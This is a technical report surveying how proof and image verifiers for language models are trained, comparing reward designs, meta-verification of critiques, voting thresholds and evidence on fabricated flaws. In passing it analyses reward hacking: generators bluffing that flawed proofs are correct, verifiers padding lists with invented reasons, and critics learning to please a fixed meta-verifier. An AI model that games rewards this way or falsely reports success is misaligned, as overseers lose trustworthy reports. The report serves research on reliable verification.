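Kong and colleagues used their four-level grade (1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0) as the whole reward. For each proof, the verifier wrote 16 critiques and gpt-oss-120b graded each one. This reward penalises missed flaws, but it penalises invented ones less than DeepSeek's does. A critique that rejects an invalid proof for entirely false reasons gets 0.5, compared with 0 in DeepSeek's scheme. Even so, training with this reward produced a better verifier than rewarding verdicts alone.

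Wang, Liu and colleagues also multiplied a reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons. The second reward was average precision, a search-engine measure that favours putting the right items first. At each reason in the model's list that matches a human one, it takes the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If people gave two reasons and the model lists both with an invented one between them, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If the invented reason comes first, the reward drops to about 0.58. If it comes last, the reward is a full 1, because the calculation ignores anything after the final match, so the model isn't discouraged from adding invented reasons at the end.

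*EnGRICH* (2026) avoids that gap with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An invented reason lowers precision wherever it appears. If a critique gives both human reasons and one invented reason, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the score is 0.8. *R-Align* (2026) takes the strictest approach, giving a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and a second model approves the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. This removes the partial credit that rewards long lists, but a critique with one false claim may get no more reward than one whose claims are all false.

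A reference written by a person also makes the check more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested this on 49 critiques whose correctness they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly on its own and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. The sample is small and the critiques weren't of proofs, but the result suggests that a meta-verifier without a reference is far from the perfect one assumed in the table.

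### Training one model for both tasks

Shao and colleagues trained the improved verifier on two datasets at once. It earned the three-part reward for critiquing proofs that experts had scored, and the meta-verifier's reward on the set of critiques that experts had graded. Its own critiques improved with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs.

The critiques a meta-verifier grades change during this training. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on critiques from an early verifier, then used it to grade a verifier whose critiques kept changing. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that their equivalent of a meta-verifier gradually became less accurate during the critic's training if they left it fixed, but stayed accurate if they updated it at every step on examples with human critiques.

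### Rewarding a model for criticising its own proof

The combined model also helped train the proof generator. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward.

The generator writes a proof and then a critique of it in the verifier's format, ending with a score *s′*. The verifier gives the proof its own score, *s*, and grades the self-critique as a meta-verifier would, which gives *ms*. The reward is

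$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left[\,0.76 \cdot s + 0.24 \cdot \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) \cdot ms\,\right]$$

The proof accounts for 76% of the reward and the self-critique for 24%. The possible outcomes include these:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-critique | Self-score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports no flaws | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Invents a minor flaw | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Reports the real flaw | 0.5 | 0.62 |
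| 0.5 | Reports no flaws | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Reports the real flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Invents a different flaw | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0 | Reports no flaws | 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, an accurate self-critique earns a higher reward than a false claim of success. The two factors in the second term deal with different kinds of dishonesty. A self-critique that reports no flaws always passes the meta-verifier's check, so only the score factor penalises false claims of success. The meta factor prevents the generator from earning the 0.24 by writing a bad proof and reporting a flaw that isn't there.

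Honesty can't make up for a bad proof, though. Fully admitting that a proof failed earns less than half as much as bluffing about a proof with a minor error. The generator earns the most reward by finding and repairing flaws before it answers, which is what Shao and colleagues wanted. Their prompt gives the generator the grading rules and warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" This incentive depends on the verifier catching the flaws. If it overlooks them, it scores the proof 1 and a bluff earns the full reward.

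### When the verdict is wrong, the explanation earns nothing

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues against multiplying the factors. The paper deals with images rather than proofs. Its verifier decides whether an image matches a description and, if it doesn't, draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around the error. Training the verifier required mismatches with known locations. In some examples, GPT-5 altered an accurate description, perhaps by adding an object, and supplied the box. In others, software erased an object from the image, and the box marked where the object had been.

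They call the DeepSeek-style reward joint training. Leaving out the format reward, it is

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{acc}} & \text{if the image matches the description} \\ R_{\text{acc}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the meta reward depends on the box. If the verifier accepts an image that has an error, its reward is 0, which doesn't indicate where the error was.

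Zhang and colleagues state this as a lemma about the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's weights to increase its expected reward. Every part of the gradient that concerns the explanation contains the accuracy reward as a factor:

$$\nabla_\theta J^{(e)}_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{acc}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(e) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, \hat{y})\right]$$

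Here *J* is the expected reward and θ stands for the model's weights. The last term is the change in weights that would make explanation *e* more likely, given the input *x* and the verdict *ŷ*. When the verdict is wrong, the whole product is zero. It follows that the size of this gradient has an upper limit proportional to the verifier's accuracy, *p*<sub>acc</sub>:

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta J^{(e)}_{\text{joint}}\right\| \le p_{\text{acc}} \cdot C$$

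*C* is the largest size that the explanation's gradient would have on any training example if the verdict were right. (The theorem in the main text uses an average instead, but the proof supports only the maximum.) A second result is that the signal-to-noise ratio of the explanation's gradient is at most *p*<sub>acc</sub> times what it would be without the accuracy factor. The derivation treats the verdict's correctness as independent of the explanation's gradient, which is doubtful, since obvious errors are probably easier both to notice and to locate.

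Zhang and colleagues warn that the signal nearly disappears early in training, when accuracy is far below 1. This is probably too pessimistic for a yes-or-no verdict, because even guessing is right about half the time on a balanced set, and their two models started at about 65% on the main benchmark. But explanations matter only for flawed inputs, and many verifiers do worse on those. For example, gpt-oss-120b accepted most of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' tests, so a yes-or-no version of the joint reward would give it no feedback about where those proofs went wrong. DeepSeek's reward is a little less strict because its score reward has a middle value and is zero only when the verifier is wrong by a full point.

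The proposed alternative is decoupled training. Half of the original examples have errors, and Zhang and colleagues made a second copy of that half. They used the full original set to reward only the verdict, and the copies to reward only the position of the box. The model therefore gets feedback on where errors are, whether or not it would have noticed them. They tried both methods on OmniVerifier-7B, an earlier image verifier, and on Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model from Alibaba that reads images and text:

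| Test | Model | Before training | Joint | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts (ViVerBench) | OmniVerifier-7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.668 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Locating errors, synthetic images | OmniVerifier-7B | 0.290 | 0.545 | 0.710 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.375 | 0.665 | 0.780 |
| Locating errors, real images | OmniVerifier-7B | 0.265 | 0.495 | 0.670 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.725 |

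Decoupling improved error location by 12 to 18 percentage points over joint training, but improved verdicts by less than one point. Verdict results also varied by task. After decoupled training, OmniVerifier-7B's score rose from 0.527 to 0.710 on checking counts but fell from 0.728 to 0.589 on robotics tasks. The copied examples made each training batch 50% larger, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal batch sizes, and decoupled training still did better. They haven't tested larger models, which they expect joint training to harm somewhat less because those models' verdicts are already more accurate.

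Two studies of models that choose between answers seem to suggest the opposite. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong choices almost always came with poor critiques, so they gave the critique no reward when the choice was wrong. They reported that removing this restriction lowered average accuracy over seven test sets from 0.648 to 0.628. But the seven scores they list for the restricted version average only 0.634, so the real drop may be much smaller, and the unrestricted version did slightly better on two of the sets. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to make choices that contradicted its own reasoning.

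Neither study tested decoupling as Zhang and colleagues did it. Removing the restriction lets a response with a wrong verdict earn some reward for its reasons, and rewarding only the reasons leaves the verdict with no reward. Decoupled training keeps a separate reward for the verdict but doesn't reward any verdict on the copied examples. The equivalent for proofs would be to give the verifier extra proofs known to be flawed and, on those, reward it only for finding the flaw. None of these experiments used proofs, so it is unclear whether the large gains in locating errors would carry over.

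### Scoring a box instead of a sentence

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could replace the model that checks explanations. In one version, the verifier explained the error in words, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, judged whether this meant the same as the reference explanation. In the other, the verifier drew a box, and a program divided the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. The meta reward was 1 if this ratio was at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise. For example, if both boxes are 10 units square and one is shifted sideways by 2 units, they share 80 square units out of 120, and the ratio of 0.67 passes, but a shift of 3 units lowers it to 0.54, which fails.

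Training with boxes and training with text produced nearly identical results, although the paper's headline finding is that boxes "beat" text. On ViVerBench, OmniVerifier-7B scored 0.661 after training with boxes and 0.662 with text, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with text. Asking for a single point inside the correct box worked equally well. With boxes, computing the reward took 0.021 milliseconds per response instead of 20.2, and each training step took about a fifth less time. Boxes are also checked by a rule, so persuasive wording can't affect the result as it might with a model.

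A box shows where an error is but not what it is. The closest equivalent in a proof is a step number, which a program could also check against an expert's annotation. But a verifier could earn the reward by flagging the right step for a false reason, so a person or model would still have to check the reason.

Knowing where an error is also helps to repair the image. The final verifier, OmniVerifier-M1, is Qwen3-VL-8B after decoupled training with boxes. Zhang and colleagues connected it to image generators in a loop of up to ten rounds. In each round, the verifier draws a box around an error and instructs the generator to add, delete or modify something, and the generator edits the image. On WISE, a test of images that require general knowledge, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.83 alone, 0.86 with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as the verifier, and 0.88 with OmniVerifier-M1. Image editors often changed parts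 of the picture outside the box, which limited the benefit of locating the error precisely.

### Filtering the training examples

The check can also apply to the training data instead of the reward. The verifiers in *CAPE* learn through supervised fine-tuning, imitating example critiques rather than earning rewards for their own. Experts first label 500 to 1,000 outputs under a written rubric, which the developers revise if the experts disagree too much. The verifier then learns to give a score and list specific issues with their locations. A separate meta-verifier looks for invented flaws in the training examples, and examples that contain them are removed or given less weight.

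Filtering is simpler than changing the reward, but less precise. Removing a critique that contains both the factoring complaint and the reused *k* loses the correct claim along with the false one, while giving the critique less weight keeps some of each. Filtering also only reduces the number of bad examples the verifier imitates, whereas a meta reward penalises the verifier for flaws it invents itself. *CAPE* also gives DeepSeek's three-part product as the training objective, but doesn't explain how the reward and the imitation fit together.

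## Where is the threshold set, and what does it cost?

During training, a meta-verifier's grade can go directly into the reward without a threshold. In other uses, someone has to decide what score, or how many votes, a claimed flaw needs to count. Raising that threshold filters out more fabricated flaws but also more real ones.

The simplest threshold is a cut-off for each claim, like the one in *CAPE*'s filter. *CAPE* calls this cut-off θ but doesn't give a value or explain how to choose one.

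Shao and colleagues used votes instead. They wanted to label new proofs automatically, so that the verifier could keep learning from harder proofs without waiting for experts. The procedure has three steps:

1. The verifier writes *n* separate critiques of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports flaws (a score of 0 or 0.5) *m* times, and a majority of these checks must support the critique to confirm it.
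3. If the meta-verifier confirms at least *k* of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no critique at all, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a human expert.

The paper gives no values for *n*, *m* or *k*. The table shows some possible results with *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, chosen only for illustration:

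| Scores in the eight critiques | Critiques confirmed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Three 0s, five 1s | Two of the 0s | 0 |
| One 0.5, seven 1s | None | 1 |
| One 0, seven 1s | The 0 | None |
| One 0, four 0.5s, three 1s | All four 0.5s | None |

In the third row, one confirmed critique is too few for a label of 0 but enough to rule out a label of 1. The last row follows from a literal reading of the rules. Although the meta-verifier rejected the harshest critique, that critique still sets the lowest score, which prevents the label of 0.5 that the other four support.

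The procedure can decline to label a proof, so many doubtful proofs are discarded or sent to experts instead of being labeled wrongly. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human annotation entirely, so Shao and colleagues presumably discarded the doubtful proofs. The proofs that are hardest to judge are the most likely to be discarded, and those were the ones the procedure was meant to supply. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

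### What a filter gains and loses

The effect of any such filter on a critique depends on two rates. Let *t* be the share of real flaws that it keeps and *f* the share of invented flaws that it keeps. If π is the precision before filtering, then

$$\text{precision after} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} \qquad\qquad \text{recall after} = \text{recall before} \times t$$

Suppose a verifier makes 100 claims, of which 81 are real and 19 invented, which is the starting rate that *CAPE* reports. Suppose also that one check keeps 80% of the real flaws and 30% of the invented ones. The table compares a single check with a majority vote of five:

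| Second check | Real flaws kept | Invented flaws kept | Invented share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 19 | 19% |
| One check | 64.8 | 5.7 | 8.1% |
| Majority of five independent checks | 76.3 | 3.1 | 3.9% |
| Majority of five checks that always agree | 64.8 | 5.7 | 8.1% |

One check removes most of the invented flaws but also dismisses about 16 real ones. A majority vote of five independent checks does better on both counts because it corrects occasional mistakes in either direction. It keeps 94% of the real flaws, dismissing about 5, and keeps 16% of the invented ones.

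Raising the cut-off, by contrast, lowers both rates. Suppose a stricter θ kept half of the real flaws and a tenth of the invented ones. About 4.5% of the remaining claims would be invented, close to the result of the five-check vote, but the filter would dismiss 40 real flaws, compared with 5 for the vote. CriticGPT's length bonus involves a similar trade-off, though it acts on whole critiques.

Precision after filtering depends on the ratio of *t* to *f*. Before the check, there are 81 real flaws for every 19 invented ones, or about 4.3 to 1. One check multiplies this ratio by 0.8/0.3, giving about 11.4 to 1. A stricter cut-off therefore improves precision only if it removes a larger proportion of the invented flaws than of the real ones.

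The result also depends on what share of the verifier's claims were invented to begin with. If half were, the same single check would leave 27% invented. A filter can't raise recall, because it can't add flaws that the verifier missed.

### When more votes don't help

Voting helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Five checks that always agree take five times as much compute as one and are no more accurate. Checks that share some errors fall between the two cases in the table. *JuryProbe* (2026), a method for deciding when to distrust a panel of AI judges, is based on the observation that all the judges can accept the same false claim more often than they would if their errors were independent.

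Extra votes can make a filter worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on how to allocate computing power when verifiers are imperfect, gives a theoretical example about accepting answers, and the same arithmetic applies to claimed flaws. In the example, 40% of the answers are right. The verifier always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% fool the verifier three times out of four, and the other 40% fool it one time in twenty.

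A single check accepts 47% of the wrong answers. With enough votes, the majority accepts every wrong answer that the verifier accepts more than half the time, and these make up 60% of the wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%. The result of a large vote therefore depends on how many invented flaws would pass most checks, which can't be determined from the average error rate of one check. *CAPE* recommends majority voting to reduce the invented flaws that remain after its filter, but the benefit depends on this unknown number.

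### Rejecting a proof on any objection

Many proof-checking systems reject a proof if even one of several readings finds an error, which is stricter than a majority vote. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) named this approach in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* and tested it in isolation, having found that majority voting barely improved verification. Models often overlook an error, so the readings that notice it may be outvoted. If each of eight readings independently has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 83%, but the chance that five or more do is 1%.

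This explains why Shao and colleagues' procedure uses different rules for its two stages. A critic may notice a flaw only rarely, so a few critiques are enough to count against a proof. Checking a flaw that has already been named should be easier, and if most checks are correct, a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

Pessimistic verification has an obvious danger, which is that it also lets a single fabricated flaw sink a valid proof. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of inventing a flaw, eight readings reject 34% of valid proofs, and 64 readings reject 96%. A second check on each objection reduces the damage. The next table assumes the same 5%, a 20% chance per reading of noticing the real flaw in a flawed proof, and the filter from the earlier example:

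| Second check on each objection | Valid proofs rejected, 8 readings | Flawed proofs caught, 8 readings | Valid proofs rejected, 64 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 83% | 96% |
| One check | 11% | 75% | 62% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 81% | 41% |

With eight readings, the five-check vote prevents most wrongful rejections and lets few extra flawed proofs through. With 64 readings, it still rejects two in five valid proofs, because each reading is another chance for even a good filter to accept a false report of a flaw.

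In tests, pessimistic verification has rejected far fewer valid proofs than it would if the readings erred independently. Kong and colleagues had their trained verifier read each proof eight times and accepted it only if it passed every time. On 94 held-out proofs, TNR rose from 77.0 to 85.0, while TPR fell only from 81.4 to 79.4. The balanced F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two rates, rose from 79.1 to 82.1.

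If the eight readings had been independent, TPR would have fallen to about 19%, so they must have mostly agreed with one another. Because they agreed, they rejected fewer valid proofs, but they still accepted 15% of invalid ones, whereas independent readings would have caught nearly all of those. The test was also small, so a two-point change in TPR amounts to fewer than two proofs.

Huang and colleagues found a larger drop in TPR, from 91.7% to 85.0%, with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. TNR rose from about 66% (calculated from the balanced F1 score) to 81.6%. They used a progressive version of the method, in which the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. This takes at most seven checks.

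### Were the rejected proofs really valid?

Some of the apparent cost comes from mistakes in the benchmark. Huang and colleagues examined 10 to 20 proofs per model that the human graders had marked as correct but the progressive method had rejected. They sorted the models' objections into three groups:

| Model | Critical error that the graders had missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
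| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers concluded that, for the stronger models, most of the apparent fall in TPR was not real. Their samples are small and they were judging their own method, but they published the cases so others can inspect them.

The table also suggests that a meta-verifier could help the small Qwen model more than GPT-5. Nearly all of the Qwen model's objections were unfounded, so checking whether the claimed flaw exists could have prevented most of these rejections. For GPT-5, the same check would have prevented only two of the twenty. Another nine depended on how serious an error has to be to invalidate a proof.

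The threshold for seriousness can be written in plain language. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) rewrote proofs as short, self-contained modules and had a model check each one. Another model, the calibrator, then used all the error reports and a description of how strict to be to decide which errors counted. A mathematician could ask the calibrator to ignore typos in a draft but report them before publication.

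Barkallah and colleagues repeated the whole process up to eight times and kept every error that any run reported. They compared it with a model that read the original proof directly under the same rule. On competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, but Barkallah's method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. Their method did less well without the calibrator, although the modules also contributed to the improvement.

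Repetition helped much less on 16 research-level proofs. The direct method found 54% of the errors that human referees had reported, and more runs hardly raised this figure. For the modular method, more runs raised it from 66% to 71%. A stricter voting rule cannot catch errors that every run overlooks.

### When is a strict rule worth its cost?

Rejecting a valid proof does less harm when there are more chances to find another. In their most intensive searches for olympiad solutions, Shao and colleagues looked for a proof that passed all 64 critiques. If each critique independently had a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, only about 4% of valid proofs would pass. For half of them to pass, the chance would have to be about 1%.

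But only one proof had to pass for the search to succeed. The search started with 64 candidates and produced up to 512 revised proofs in each of up to 16 rounds. When a system can generate so many candidates, wrongly rejecting a valid one mainly wastes computing power. The same rule would be much more harmful if it were used to grade a student's only proof.

Huang and Yang chose a milder version for their olympiad system, which accepts a proof after it passes five runs out of five. If 5% of runs on valid proofs reported an invented flaw, that rule would reject 23% of valid proofs, or fewer if the optional review of the bug report removed some of the false issues first.

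Repeated readings also cost money. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, reading each proof once cost 0.6 cents per proof and gave a balanced F1 score of 0.78. Reading each proof twelve times raised the score to 0.87 but cost 7.1 cents. The progressive method achieved most of that improvement, scoring 0.85, for 1.4 cents, about a fifth of the price.

Using different models can also make unanimity more informative, because they may be less likely to share mistakes. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents searching for proofs of an open problem, describes twelve occasions when verifiers judged a proposed solution. On three, a Gemini verifier approved an attempt that a GPT verifier rejected. Any rule requiring more than one approval would have blocked these attempts, so a simple majority could have been enough.

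It is harder to tell how many valid proofs are lost by requiring models to agree. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex accepted 39 of 57 mathematical solutions and Anthropic's Claude accepted 36. Both accepted 32, so requiring agreement removed seven solutions that Codex had accepted and four that Claude had accepted. The study had no definitive judgment of which solutions were valid, so the removed solutions could have been flawed or correct.

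### Requiring more than one confirmed critique

Shao and colleagues' *k* is a compromise between a majority rule and a rule that rejects a proof on any objection. The following figures use the earlier assumptions of 64 critiques per proof and five independent checks on each critique that reports a flaw. They also assume that all the critiques reporting a flaw give the proof the same score. The chance of wrongly labelling a valid proof as flawed is 41% if *k* is 1, 10% if *k* is 2, and 1.6% if *k* is 3. Even with *k* at 3, the procedure would correctly label more than 99.9% of flawed proofs.

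The threshold leaves many proofs unlabelled. With *k* at 3, 59% of the valid proofs would get the correct label of 1, and 39% would get no label because the meta-verifier had confirmed one or two invented flaws. Raising *k* removes wrong labels from valid proofs but doesn't increase the share that get a 1, since a single confirmed critique is enough to prevent it.

These figures again assume independence. Some fabricated flaws are easy to believe, such as an alleged error in a correct step that looks like a common mistake. If many critiques report the same false flaw and most checks accept it, a higher *k* offers little protection.

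### Choosing the threshold by its cost

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses research problems for which AI produces many solutions, few are valid, and experts have time to read only some of them. It limits the share of valid solutions rejected, for example to 5%, and then chooses the threshold that rejects the most invalid solutions within that limit. In this report's terms, a 5% limit means maximising TNR while keeping TPR at 95% or more.

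The OSVerify system has one component that proposes errors and another that validates them. The proposer reads the solution as a whole and then in progressively smaller parts. The validator judges each proposed error separately, labeling it not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this several times for each error, and the share of "substantial" labels becomes the error's score. OSVerify rejects the solution if any error's score reaches the threshold.

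This takes a vote on each claimed error and rejects the solution if any one error gets enough votes. Suppose the validator judges each error ten times and the threshold is 0.8. The solution would be rejected if one error were judged "substantial" eight times, but not if ten errors were each judged "substantial" four times.

Nie and colleagues also calculated how the threshold affects the experts' workload. If *p* is the share of solutions that are valid, the average number that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

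$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p \cdot \text{TPR}}$$

The table shows TNR for three methods using gpt-oss-120b. In the voting method, the model judges the whole solution repeatedly, and the threshold applies to the share of judgments that reject it.

| Problems | Limit on valid solutions rejected | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.8% |
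| Putnam100 | 5% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 5% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 5% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If one solution in twenty were valid and the true positive rate were exactly 95%, then based on the Putnam100 figures at the 5% limit, a person would read about 13 solutions for each valid one with voting, 7 with OSVerify and 3 with the trained validator.

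In the first row, the threshold must not reject any valid solution. Without training, the validator could meet this requirement only by passing everything, because any threshold low enough to reject some invalid solutions also rejected at least one valid one. One persistent fabricated flaw in one valid solution is enough to cause this. Training made the validator much better at telling such flaws from substantial ones.

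Nie and colleagues used another threshold to label their training data, this time with published values. They labelled every proposed error in a valid solution as not substantial. For invalid solutions, they gave the untrained validator the reference answer and had it judge each proposed error five times. They labelled an error as substantial if at least three judgments agreed that it was, and otherwise discarded it. Like Shao and colleagues, they preferred losing uncertain examples to risking wrong labels.

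OSVerify also provides some of the evidence Shao and colleagues lacked that checking a named flaw is easier. On FirstProof-Eval, Nie and colleagues measured how well gpt-oss-120b's scores separated good cases from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. The two tasks involve different items, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

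The TNR figures depend on a well-chosen threshold. Nie and colleagues chose theirs using benchmarks with known answers and set aside the problem of choosing one in advance. They suggest estimating it from a small sample or borrowing it from similar problems. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate: a threshold that rejects none of 20 valid proofs could still reject as many as 14% of valid proofs overall (the upper limit at 95% confidence). In a field where valid solutions are rare, even 20 may be hard to find.

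*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a more informative way to calibrate a strict voting rule. An AI verifier reviews each response eight times, and the researchers fix its settings and record its verdicts before seeing any human labels. People then judge a sample of accepted and rejected responses. The protocol includes both the overall error rates and the share of responses that people accept at each number of clean reviews. If people accepted responses with seven clean reviews about as often as those with eight, requiring unanimity would reject good work for little benefit.

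## How far do fabricated flaws fall?

Shao and colleagues and *CAPE* both report large improvements from meta-verification, but neither documents a count by human experts of the fabricated flaws. Studies that use human labels have more mixed results, and most of them measure something slightly different.

### A grade from the model that gave the reward

Shao and colleagues tested their verifier before and after adding the meta reward, using held-out proofs that experts had scored. The average grade of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The steady accuracy rules out the possibility that the verifier raised its grade by no longer reporting flaws. That would have prevented fabrications, but it would also have led the verifier to give flawed proofs the wrong score.

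The average grade doesn't measure how often the critic fabricates flaws. Each critique gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of critiques got 0 or that 30% got 0.5, with the rest getting 1. After training, between 4% and 8% of critiques lost marks. Some of these may have lost marks for inaccurate wording or an ill-fitting score, even though every flaw they claimed was real.

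The average also includes critiques that correctly find no flaws in a valid proof, which have no claims to check and score 1. If these made up half of the held-out critiques both before and after training, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. Shao and colleagues don't give the actual proportion.

A more serious problem is that the meta-verifier that graded these critiques had also supplied the training reward, so training pushed the verifier towards critiques that this model scores highly. If the meta-verifier too readily marks as correct the complaint that a proof has skipped a case, the verifier could learn to raise its grade by making that complaint even where no case is missing. Testing on new proofs doesn't remove the problem, because the meta-verifier has the same weakness there. Earlier research that *CAPE* cites found this pattern in a simulation, where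 one reward model's scores kept rising during training while those of a second model, which stood in for human judges, eventually fell. Zhang and colleagues' results on images avoid this problem because a program compared each box with a known location.

Some of the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 is probably real, because the meta-verifier had learned from experts' grades. Experts could measure how much by grading a sample of critiques from before and after, but Shao and colleagues report no such comparison. They mention that their automatic labels agree with experts, but that agreement is about the scores of whole proofs, not the critiques.

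There is some indirect evidence about the final model, which typically identified real flaws in its own proofs on competition problems it hadn't fully solved. But there is no comparison with a model trained without the meta reward.

NVIDIA's follow-up, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), describes a version of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model trained on 414,890 examples, of which 52,016 were meta-verifications. NVIDIA's system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. During the competition, it accepted a proof only if all 16 of its verifiers' judgments gave full marks, with no separate check on the flaws they reported. Half of those judgments came from another version of the model, trained only to write proofs. Moshkov and colleagues had also dropped DeepSeek's reward for accurate self-criticism. The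 result shows that a system can do very well without these parts of DeepSeek's method, but a competition score doesn't measure how often the verifiers invented flaws.

### From 19% to 4%, but 19% of what?

*CAPE* has the only figures that appear to be actual rates of fabrication. Its author, David Ball, writes that verifiers "hallucinate issues 19% of the time" without meta-verification and 4% of the time with it. Ball doesn't say how many critiques or claims the figures cover, who decided which issues were fabricated, or which of the paper's three subjects (arguments, proofs and code) the figures came from.

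The phrase "of the time" could also mean either the share of claimed flaws that are fabricated or the share of critiques that contain at least one fabricated flaw. These shares can differ by as much as the reported improvement. If a verifier claims five flaws per critique and each has an independent 4% chance of being fabricated, about 18% of its critiques contain a fabricated flaw. Ball presumably used the same definition for both figures, but we can't compare them with another system's results without knowing which one.

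The meaning of "with it" is also unclear. *CAPE* uses meta-verification to delete individual issues from a critique, to filter training examples, and as part of a reward. The figures don't separate these uses, so they don't show whether the verifier has learned to invent fewer flaws or still invents them and has them removed afterwards.

It is also unclear which models were used. *CAPE* names "Llama-4-8B-Instruct" as its base model and mentions Llama 4 versions with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, have about 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. The sizes in *CAPE* match the earlier Llama 3 family, so this could be a naming mistake, but anyone trying to repeat the experiment would have to guess which model to use.

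*CAPE* also relies heavily on its own verifiers to judge its results. For proofs, the share of steps that its verifier rated valid was 16.6 percentage points higher with *CAPE*'s training than with a standard method based on human preferences. The share of correct final answers, which doesn't depend on the verifier's ratings, was 10.4 points higher. Arguments and code showed a similar gap. Step validity and answer correctness are different measures, so the gap doesn't prove that the verifier was too lenient, but it is a reason not to rely on the verifier's ratings alone.

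The 19% and 4% figures are best treated as an unverified report that filtering helped in one project. They are too poorly documented to support an estimate of how much another system would gain.

### Does rewarding the explanation improve the verdict?

Kong and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, but on a different question. They trained one verifier with a reward for its verdict alone and another with a reward that also depended on its reasons. They then compared the verdicts with experts' on 94 held-out proofs:

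| Training | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Invalid proofs rejected (TNR) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |

The test used only verdicts, so the model that had graded the reasons during training played no part in scoring it. Rewarding the reasons raised TNR by 4.8 points over rewarding verdicts alone. This suggests that a verifier that has to find the actual error gets better at noticing that there is one. But the evidence is thin, because 4.8 points would be fewer than five proofs even if all 94 had been invalid, and Kong and colleagues give no margin of error.

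The TPR column is more informative about fabricated flaws. When a verifier rejects a valid proof, its objection must be either fabricated or too minor to matter. Rewarding the verifier's reasons hardly reduced these rejections. It rejected 33.9% of valid proofs, compared with 34.5% when only the verdict was rewarded. Both rates are higher than the 23.9% before training.

The reward explains the lack of improvement. For a valid proof, Kong and colleagues' scheme gives 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, whatever the reasons, just as a reward for the verdict alone would. The two schemes differ only on invalid proofs.

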